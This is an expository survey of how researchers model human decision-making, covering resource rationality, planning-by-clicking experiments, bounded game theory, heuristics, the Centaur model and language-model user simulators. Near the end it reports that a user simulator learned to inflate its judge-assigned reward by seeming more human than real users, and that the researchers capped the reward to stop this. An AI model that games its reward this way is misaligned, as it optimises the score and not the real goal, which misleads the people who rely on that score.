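$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a brain $B$ can carry out, and $u$ is the value of the resulting decision. The cost depends on the time $t_h$ the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ it uses, and the value $\lambda$ those resources would have elsewhere. Both expectations depend on the person's situation and environment. The model must also specify which operations the brain can perform, and might include counting and recall but not the direct application of Bayes' rule.

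### When another thought is worth its cost

Suppose a person knows a route worth 4 points and could stop to work out the value of another, which is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. The person would switch only if the answer were 5 or 10, gaining 1 or 6 points. The expected gain from working it out is therefore (1 + 6)/4 = 1.75 points, so it is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 1.75 points. If the known route were worth 8 points, the person would switch only for a 10, and the expected gain would be 2/4 = 0.5 points.

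Now suppose there are many unknown routes of this kind and examining each one costs 1 point. When the best route known so far is worth $v$, where $v$ is between 5 and 10, examining another brings an expected gain of $(10-v)/4$, which equals the cost at $v=6$. The best procedure is to examine routes one at a time and stop at the first worth at least 6 points.

This is Simon's satisficing with an aspiration level set by the cost of thinking. If the cost rises to 2 points, the level drops to 3.5, and a person who already has the 4-point route should not look at all. Lieder and Griffiths cite a more general result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems with costly information.

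Costly thinking can also make apparent irrationality look sensible. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to choose each about as often as it pays, instead of always choosing the better one. Suppose option A pays in 70 percent of rounds and option B in the other 30 percent. A person who imagines one outcome before each choice, and picks whichever option it favours, will choose A 70 percent of the time and win 58 percent of rounds. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises this to about 61 percent. Three times the mental work may not be worth three extra wins in a hundred rounds. (Always choosing A would win 70 percent with no imagining at all, but the person would first have to learn that A is better.)

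### Do people plan this way?

Psychologists usually cannot see the steps of someone's planning. In 2022, a team of the theory's supporters made these steps visible with a task in which people had to click to look ahead. In the first of four experiments, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each place in the web held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and the spider collected the points on its path. Participants could reveal the points at a place by clicking on it, but each click took three seconds. They could only click outwards from the start, and could stop clicking and move the spider at any time.

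The researchers then calculated the best clicking strategy. They treated planning as a decision problem of its own, in which the state is everything revealed so far and the actions are to reveal another place or to stop. Each click carries a penalty, and stopping yields the expected value of the best route found. Apart from the settings for random error, the model has one adjustable number, the penalty for a click. They compared this model with 48 heuristic models. These combined three orders of search with various rules for cutting the search short, and had three to nine adjustable numbers.

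Participants earned about 0.9 points less per round than was possible with the number of clicks they made, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model gave the best prediction for 45 participants. A version of "best-first" search, which always looks further along the most promising route, gave the best prediction for another 41. In this web, best-first search is close to optimal.

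The next experiment was a stronger test because the researchers varied where large rewards and penalties could appear. The optimal strategy was to check the first step of every path if they could appear only there, and to follow one path to its end before trying another if they could appear only at the last step. People changed their strategy accordingly. In a third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and they tended to look at the final places first when the largest rewards were there. Each fixed heuristic could explain some of this behaviour, but people evidently chose among them to suit the task.

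People also consistently departed from the optimum by preferring to look ahead in the order in which they would travel, even when another order was just as informative. When rewards were the same size everywhere, 92 percent of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76 percent for the optimal model. In the fourth experiment, where people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, the optimal model predicted their behaviour best only after the researchers added a preference for searching forwards. Without that preference, a simple heuristic that checks the nearest places first predicted it better.

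The researchers suggest that working backwards takes extra mental effort. That is plausible, but it shows how easily the theory can be adjusted after a failed prediction. In the procedure Lieder and Griffiths recommend, a modeller derives the best heuristic, compares it with people's behaviour, and revises the assumed mental limits if the two differ. With enough freedom to choose those limits, the modeller could make almost any behaviour optimal. The best protection is to test a model with few adjustable parameters on several tasks. Here, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour better than the flexible heuristic models in seven of the eight environments.

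Other evidence is less favourable. Lieder and Griffiths report that when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than would maximise their earnings in the time available. Steixner-Kumar and colleagues found that people playing the Tiger game listened too little under one set of stakes and too much under another, which is also hard for the theory to explain. An extra mental cost for each growl would reduce listening in both cases, so the theory would need a different cost, such as the effort of working out how the stakes should change one's usual habit.

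The clicking experiments also tested the theory under favourable conditions. Participants had practice and quick feedback, the screen kept showing what they had found, and nothing in the web was random once they had seen it. They also had no opponent or partner. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people adapt their planning to simple tasks, but they provide no evidence about how people plan when someone else is planning too. Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their approach mainly as a way to build and test models.

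### Inferring how long someone thought

An agent that models a person can use the same idea in reverse to infer from the person's actions how much thinking they did. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, contrast this with softmax choice, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the mistaken option is. Suppose someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one goes to the orange star when the way is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the orange star is deep in a maze. If the best path to the orange star is equally long in both cases, the values of the options are the same, so softmax choice predicts the same behaviour, whereas a model of someone who looks only a few steps ahead predicts the difference.

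Jacob and colleagues assume that the person runs a planning procedure for some number of steps, $\beta$, and then acts on the result. The observer does not know $\beta$, so the model averages over the possibilities:

$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\sum_{\beta}p(\beta\mid\eta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ for a planner with goals $R$ who stops after $\beta$ steps, and $\eta$ describes how often a person or group uses each value of $\beta$. Fitting the model to recorded actions yields estimates of the goals and the number of planning steps, although a planner who stops early can sometimes look like one with different goals.

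Rerunning the planning procedure for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" procedures, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single run of 100 steps also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets, so checking every budget takes the observer about as long as checking the largest.

They tried the method on three tasks. The first used simulated agents searching for exits from a maze, where the budget was the number of steps they looked ahead, from 1 to 20. The second used records of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A careful speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. The budget here was the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other. The third used human chess games, where the budget was the number of positions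 a player considers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the agent's next action in the maze, the colour the speaker meant, and the player's next move in chess.

| Task | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | 44 | 20 (softmax) |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0 | 83.9 (softmax) |
| Colours, games grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 (softmax) |
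| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17 | 43.77 (adjustable search) |

The large advantage is in the maze, where the simulated agents planned exactly as the budget model assumes, so it shows that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are true. With human data, the advantage nearly disappears. In the colour game, a model with no reasoning about the other player was right 83.3 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. In chess, the budget model was compared with a search of fixed length and an adjustable tendency to explore unusual moves, rather than with softmax choice. An imitation model scored 42.06 percent, and adding a search with the same budget for everyone raised this to 43.64 percent, which was most of the total improvement.

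The inferred budgets are more impressive than the predictions. In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's view into account. The model's only inputs were the group labels and the recorded play, with no indication of which groups ought to think more. For an agent helping a player, knowing that the player looks two moves ahead may be more useful than a slightly better guess at the next move.

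### Inferring what someone has forgotten

A person may also plan well but from false beliefs. Someone looking for a mislaid phone may search several odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model such a person as a POMDP agent with a faulty memory. The modelled user applies Bayes' rule correctly to the observations they remember, and chooses well given the resulting belief, apart from some softmax error. But memories can fade, so the belief can be wrong. (Forgetting could also produce the slow learning that Qu and colleagues captured by weakening the evidence in Bayes' rule.)

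The test is a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm at the top contains the reward, so the user has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct arm. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. With $\theta=0.4$, a single memory has a 0.6³ ≈ 22 percent chance of surviving three steps. With two separate memories, the chance that at least one survives is about 39 percent.

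The researchers trained simulated users to do as well as they could with different values of $\theta$. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. Users with $\theta = 0.4$ lingered to collect several observations, and those with $\theta = 0.7$ sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. Users who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would mistake the lingering and the return trips for random errors.

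An assistant watching the user can observe what the user has seen but not what they remember, so it keeps many guesses about $\theta$ and, for each one, many possible versions of the user's memory. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. In simulations, the average error in the estimate of $\theta$ fell by 90 percent within 45 steps. But different values of $\theta$ can produce similar behaviour, so in one run with a true value of 0.4, the assistant took some time to rule out 0.6.

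Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant intervene. It could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest a move. Reminders carried a small penalty and suggestions a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful ones. Users with severe memory loss would have forgotten a reminder at once, so it mostly told them which way to go. It usually intervened just before the user had to choose an arm.

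All of these users were simulated, and the assistant knew the rules of the maze and the kind of forgetting involved. The users always believed reminders, and they accepted suggested moves whenever they were unsure. The study shows that an assistant can identify a user's memory limit and use that knowledge, provided it has the right theory of memory. The researchers acknowledge that real forgetting is more complicated. Real people may also ignore or resent advice.

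Mustafa Mert Çelikok, Frans Oliehoek and Samuel Kaski studied a related problem in 2022, in which a person and an AI make decisions together. Their simulated people had a known type of bias, excessive optimism about how the AI would act later. The AI inferred how strong the bias was and used that estimate to steer them towards better decisions. Like Zhu's assistant, it treated the person's limits as part of the hidden state in a POMDP, much as an I-POMDP agent treats another agent's beliefs.

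### Who finds the best way to think?

Finding the best procedure for a problem can be much harder than solving the problem. The spider's web has only 17 places, and anyone who could see all the points would find the best route quickly. But working out when and where to click means considering more than four billion possible patterns of revealed points. A person who had to do that first would save no effort by thinking less about the route. Simon had made the same complaint about Stigler's theory of costly search.

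Russell and Subramanian reply that the designer finds the program and the agent only has to run it. The designer can therefore spend months on a calculation that would be impractical during a chess game. But they found optimal programs only for very simple agents, and they think strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to reach for more complex ones. They therefore suggest a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine.

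Lieder and Griffiths answer Simon in a similar way, except that evolution, childhood development and learning replace the designer. People use simple rules that have worked before instead of solving the optimisation problem each time they make a decision, and the theory predicts which rules these will be. This also explains how people can use an optimal rule without being able to say why it is optimal.

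Evolution and experience can only adapt people to situations like those they or their ancestors have faced. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and define a weaker standard, under which a heuristic need only be the best one given the information a person has acquired about the world. A modeller then has to know what that information is. This matters when people deal with a new kind of machine, because their habits may be suited to human partners instead.

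The reply also does not help an artificial agent that has to predict a person. Even if evolution has found the best heuristic, the agent still has to find it or learn it from data. Zhu and colleagues trained their simulated users for eleven levels of forgetting in advance, because computing the best behaviour during the interaction would have taken too long. In the clicking experiments, a simpler model that considered only the immediate benefit of each click predicted people poorly. The researchers do not know how people come so close to the optimal strategy so quickly.

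### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. If that thought uses limited computation, a person should optimise it too, and then optimise the way they do that, and so on without end. The economist Barton Lipman examined this regress formally in 1991. The regress resembles the nested beliefs of an I-POMDP, and a modeller could cut it off at an arbitrary level in the same way, but the result would be optimal only below the cut.

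Bounded optimality avoids the regress by counting everything the machine does as part of one program, which leaves no higher level to optimise. If a chess program spends two seconds deciding how long to think, those two seconds come off its clock. A program that skips this step and always thinks for a minute is judged by the same standard, and may do better. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one of them must be as good as all the rest.

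This settles whether a best program exists, but not how to find it. Lieder and Griffiths concede that evolution and learning have limits too, so even a resource-rational mind may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics", and they do not expect people's methods to be perfectly optimal. The regress is therefore consistent with the theory, but it leaves a gap between the best procedure and the one a person uses, which researchers have to measure.

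### Games without an equilibrium

Accounting for the effort of thinking also changes which choice is best in a game. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Pass and Halpern describe a game in which a player sees a very large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give up. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses a great deal, and giving up earns $10. Under standard game theory, which leaves out the work involved, the best choice is to give the correct answer. If the time and effort of finding it are worth more than $990 to the player, giving up is better.

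*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that a two-player game may have no Nash equilibrium, and so no stable outcome, when computation reduces players' payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. Suppose that a win earns 1 point, a loss takes away 1, and choosing at random takes effort equivalent to losing 0.01 points, while always playing the same option takes none. Against an opponent who plays each option equally often, always playing rock averages zero and choosing at random averages −0.01, so the player should stop randomising.

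The same argument works against any opponent. Some single option always does at least as well as a random mixture and saves the 0.01 points, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But every option loses to another, so if both players stick to one option, at least one of them can gain by switching, and the game has no equilibrium.

That an equilibrium may not exist is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict people by assuming that they are in equilibrium and think as well as their limits allow. Halpern and Pass give natural conditions under which one does exist. For example, suppose each player has a finite set of programs and can choose among them at random without penalty. Subtracting the penalty for running each program from its payoffs then turns the game into an ordinary finite one, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

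The missing equilibrium is less of a problem for an agent that only wants protection from its opponent. A player who keeps choosing at random still averages −0.01 points a round, whatever the other player does. The minimax guarantee still holds, minus the penalty for randomizing, which is close to zero for a computer.

Limits on computation can also create equilibria that fit human behaviour better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If two ideal players know how many rounds they will play, they will defect in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate anyway. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium is possible if the players are simple machines with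 limited memory. Halpern and Pass explain cooperation by reducing a player's payoff for the computation they use. A player who wants to defect only at the end has to keep count of the rounds, and the gain from one defection may not be worth the effort.

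## Describing people without assuming that they optimise

Softmax choice, level-k reasoning and resource rationality place different limits on people, but all of them start from the assumption that people try to maximise something. Some psychologists do without that assumption and describe the simple rules people use to decide, such as stopping at the first option that is good enough. These rules are easy to understand but may leave out a lot of behaviour. Other researchers instead train neural networks to find patterns in records of human choices. The networks predict well, but it is hard to tell what they have learned and when they will fail.

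### Rules that ignore information

A person can stop at the first good-enough option without using probabilities. Simon called this rule satisficing. Since the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied similar rules, which they call fast-and-frugal heuristics. Each specifies where to look, when to stop looking and what to choose.

A well-known example is take-the-best. Suppose a person is comparing two products, and four experts have rated each product good or bad. The person has a rough idea of which experts are more reliable, and proceeds as follows:

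1. Look at the most reliable expert's ratings of both products.
2. If that expert rated one product good and the other bad, choose the good one and stop.
3. If both ratings are the same, move on to the next most reliable expert.
4. If no expert separates the products, guess.

If the most reliable expert likes only product A and the other three like only product B, take-the-best chooses A after checking that expert's two ratings. Tallying, an even simpler rule, counts the good ratings and chooses B by three to one. A weighted sum that gives the experts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 also chooses B, by 2.1 to 0.9. If the ratings were decided by coin flips, take-the-best would use fewer than two of the four experts on average.

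Ignoring three experts looks wasteful, but it can make a decision more accurate as well as quicker. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains however much data a method has, and variance is the error caused by learning from a limited sample. A buyer who estimates four weights from a handful of past purchases will partly fit chance patterns in those purchases. Take-the-best needs only the order of the experts, so it typically has more bias but less variance, and can do better when data are scarce. With plenty of data from a stable world, the weights should do as well.

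Resource rationality also supports using shortcuts, as the best trade-off between accuracy and effort. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, reject this reading of bounded rationality. They argue that optimising requires knowing the possible states and outcomes, but people often have to act when nobody could list these in advance. The optimal solution is then undefined, so a heuristic can't approximate it.

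Their own assistant uses heuristics to work out what a person means. When asked to put "a fruit" on the table in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas, it scores each object by how well it fits the words, how prominent it has been in the session, and how well it fits the user's habits. It asks a question only if the person's meaning is still unclear. In a simulated environment, it did better than assistants based on language models. This is evidence that simple rules can be useful in a machine, but it does not show that people use the same ones.

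A collection of heuristics also needs an account of when people use each one, because otherwise a researcher can almost always find one that fits after the fact. In the experiments where people clicked to plan a route, they changed strategy to suit the task, and the resource-rational model mostly predicted their behaviour better than any fixed heuristic did.

### The "as-if" objection

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer complain more broadly in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010) that behavioural economists set out to make economics more realistic but usually kept the utility function and added parameters to it. The envy and guilt terms in Ray and colleagues' trust game are an example. A trustee who really decided this way would have to calculate both players' payoffs for every amount they could return, subtract the penalties for envy and guilt, and pick the highest total, which is more work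 than maximising money. Berg and Gigerenzer see no evidence that anyone does these calculations, so they consider such models no more realistic about how people decide than the ones they replaced.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the standard reply in 1953, when he argued that an expert billiards player shoots as if he knew the physics of the table. A theory that assumes he knows the formulas can predict his shots, and Friedman thought prediction was the only test that mattered. Berg and Gigerenzer answer that economists should then test their models on new data, since extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to old data. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models on unseen games, and those with softmax errors and limited depth of reasoning passed.

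Choices alone can tell us very little about how someone made them. Suppose a buyer gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the product with the higher total is always the one take-the-best would pick. In the example above, A wins by 1 to 0.875. A buyer who reads all eight ratings and adds them up using these weights therefore makes the same choices as one who stops at the first difference.

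A shop can predict purchases without knowing which of these buyers it is dealing with, but the difference matters when it decides where to put a safety warning, because the buyer who stops early will probably never see one beside the fourth rating. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording which ratings people look at and for how long.

### Learning choices from data

A designer who only needs to predict what people will choose can train a neural network on human choices, without a theory of how people choose. The obstacle used to be a lack of data. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of 13,006 problems, each a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain against a 50 percent chance of $10. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the data, reports that at least 15 people answered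 each problem, five times each.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Peterson's network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Peterson's team derived a theory from the network by restricting what it could do. One version had to calculate an expected utility but could learn any utility curve from the data. It learned the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. Versions with fewer restrictions predicted better, because how people valued a gamble also depended on the alternative. The team turned this finding into a model called Mixture of Theories, which switches between ways of weighing payoffs and probabilities depending on the problem.

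Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did the same for games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player, 17 times the 142 that Wright and Leyton-Brown had pooled. The 4,900 participants each played 20 games with changing partners and no feedback, making 93,460 decisions. A network given only the payoffs learned to predict the share of people choosing each action.

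The researchers used this network as an upper limit and random guessing as a lower one. They then scored every other model by its "completeness":

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{random}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{random}}-E_{\text{network}}}$$

where $E$ is the prediction error on games not used for fitting. A model that removes half of the error that the network removes is 50 percent complete.

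| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning, softmax errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning and risk aversion, with precision and beliefs about the other player's precision set for each game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning also set for each game | 97% |

In the last two models, small neural networks take the payoffs as input and set the parameters for each game. Almost all of the improvement came from letting precision vary, and letting depth vary too added only one percentage point. On average, the fitted players were far more precise than they expected others to be, as in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

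To find out what the small networks had learned, the researchers used a regression to identify the features of a game that were associated with low precision. The candidate features included how many steps of reasoning the game required, how many equilibria it had and how unequal the payoffs were. The regression produced an index of how hard a game is. In a second experiment with new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their answers when the index was high. The correlations were small (0.23 and 0.24), so the index captures only part of what makes a game difficult.

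This partly solves a problem with softmax models, whose precision parameter seemed to need a new estimate for every game. A rule based on the payoffs predicts much of how the parameter varies between games. The rule came from a network with no built-in assumption that people optimise, but in the resulting theory people still calculate expected utilities and make errors. However, every game had two actions per player and payoffs that were all gains, and players could not learn from one game to the next.

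### Centaur

Networks like these each learn one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a language model designed to predict people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, recording for each participant the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments cover gambles, memory, category learning, and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

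Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers kept its original weights fixed and added a small correction to each weight matrix $W$, giving $W+\alpha L_1L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are thin matrices with few entries. The corrections added 0.15 percent to the model's size. Training penalised only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to write instructions.

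The team first tested Centaur on participants it had not trained on, a tenth of the people in each experiment. Centaur predicted their responses better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the team had such a model for comparison. Three harder tests also changed the experiment. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a bandit task that had two in training. The last used logical reasoning problems, which the team had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean, converted from the published scores) that each model gave to the responses people made.

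| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit separate parameters to each participant. In the test with a third option, the specialised model also used parameters from the two-option task.

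Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back in as input. In a bandit task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another experiment, participants had to predict what either people or a program would do in economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur was more accurate when predicting people (64 percent) than when predicting the program (35 percent).

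### Did Centaur learn the tasks or a shortcut?

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than reproducing their behaviour. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses the right-hand option 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it has to generate the whole sequence from its own previous choices.

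Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found something similar in Centaur. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when playing by itself it switched less clearly, and in some runs not at all. In the bandit task that Binz's team had used, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz's team had compared total points and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova's followed the share of best choices from turn to turn, which can reveal differences that don't show up in a total. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and imitation.

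A related worry is that Centaur ignores the task and just continues patterns in the responses. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on four of Centaur's best tasks by deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the past choices, it beat them on two. It always did worse than with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information. But if people follow an instruction that Centaur ignores, its predictions will be wrong. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the study but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires a close look at its training data.

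The most thorough test of the shortcut theory so far gives Centaur's approach some support. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, measuring how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed information. When they removed the instructions, 84 percent of the advantage remained. When they also replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments, not only the sequence of responses.

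Part of that drop may come from unfamiliar input, since these models had never trained on text full of placeholders. A model that simply lacked information should fall no further than the level of guessing. Oh and Gobet's other test avoids this problem by shuffling the earlier trials. Their order made almost no difference to the predictions in a task with unrelated questions, but it did matter in a task where each question depended on the previous answer.

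### Has a model that predicts well explained anything?

Even if Centaur used no shortcuts, it might explain nothing. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, welcome the dataset but say that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Any serious theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data, so its success with human data does not explain why people show one pattern and not the other.

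Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make the same criticism in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) and add that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind. Kritik Bakış's news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes two of their tests. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to.

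Oh and Gobet accept that such models are not theories and propose using them to find out how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a theory predicts as well as the network, there is little left to explain. If it does worse, researchers can examine the cases where the two differ to find what the theory is missing.

Binz's team tried this on choices between two products with four expert ratings each, as in the take-the-best example. They first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum, but it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not,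 and found that people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, which lowered the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

The network led to a short formula that people can read, which is a gain. The team concludes that people combine heuristics instead of computing a weighted sum. That is harder to establish from choices, because averaging the scores of tallying and take-the-best equally also gives a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Berg and Gigerenzer could object that nobody knows whether people calculate this sum.

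An explanation would also help to say when a prediction will stop working. Oh and Gobet's models performed almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, their performance differed widely. All fourteen had beaten the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. Centaur itself does better on new tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a larger dataset, reports that Centaur's training improved predictions on new tasks by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average.

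For an agent that deals with people, the most important new situation is the one it creates itself, when people adapt to it. Psych-101 mostly covers individual learning and decision-making, and its makers still want to add economic games, among other areas. Centaur did predict people's behaviour in some economic games it had not trained on, but predicting someone who is adapting to a machine is a very different task.

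### Chatbots that play people

Many researchers and companies skip the special training and ask an ordinary chatbot to play a person. Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict what a participant would choose in each of 9,831 of Peterson's gambles. They compared the predictions with people's choices and with a rule that always takes the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people chose.

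People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, a person picks one of several sets of objects, and an observer infers what the person likes. Human observers tend to reason as if the choice were rational, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. A chatbot's imitation of a person can therefore convince a human reader and still be wrong.

These models date from 2024, but the problem partly remains in newer ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

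The training that turns a language model into an assistant is one likely cause. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study compared assistants with the raw models they came from, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The raw model predicted people better in almost every pair. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of training, but they grew with each generation of the Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.16. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details, a popular way to make it imitate a particular person, made almost no difference to its predictions for that person.

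### Simulated customers

Developers use simulated people mostly to test other programs. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to, for example, change a flight or return an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models in the customer's role, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The table shows the percentage of their turns in which the people and one of the models, GPT-4o, did certain things.

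| Turns that were or contained | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in "easy mode". The simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. If the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tended to politely try something else, while people complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

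Some of that gap may have another cause. The benchmark counts a conversation as successful only if the company's database ends up in the expected state. People rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check as successful, so some people may have accepted a different solution that suited them. The participants were also paid volunteers acting out a script, and a customer whose flight had really been cancelled might be even less patient.

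Using a more capable model did not reliably make simulations more realistic. On an index that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

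Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, blame the usual training target. Most methods reward a simulator for matching what a user actually wrote, although the same person could have written many other things. Wang's method rewards replies that are hard to tell from the user's own. A small language model reads a user's earlier messages and writes several possible replies to the current conversation. A larger model then compares each one with the real reply and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply seems to be). The reward is

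$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which means the judge cannot tell the simulator from a human, earns 0.5. Scores above 5 earn no more than a 5, because in early experiments the simulator learned to raise its score by seeming more human than real people do.

The researchers then showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked which one the real user had written. In conversations with chatbots, people picked the simulator's reply 49 percent of the time before training with the new reward and 57 percent after. In Reddit discussions, the figure rose from 41 to 50 percent. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, so the method helped on Reddit, though a simulator rewarded for matching the real reply did about as well there. With chatbots, the simulator was already at about 50 percent, and the new training pushed it higher, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

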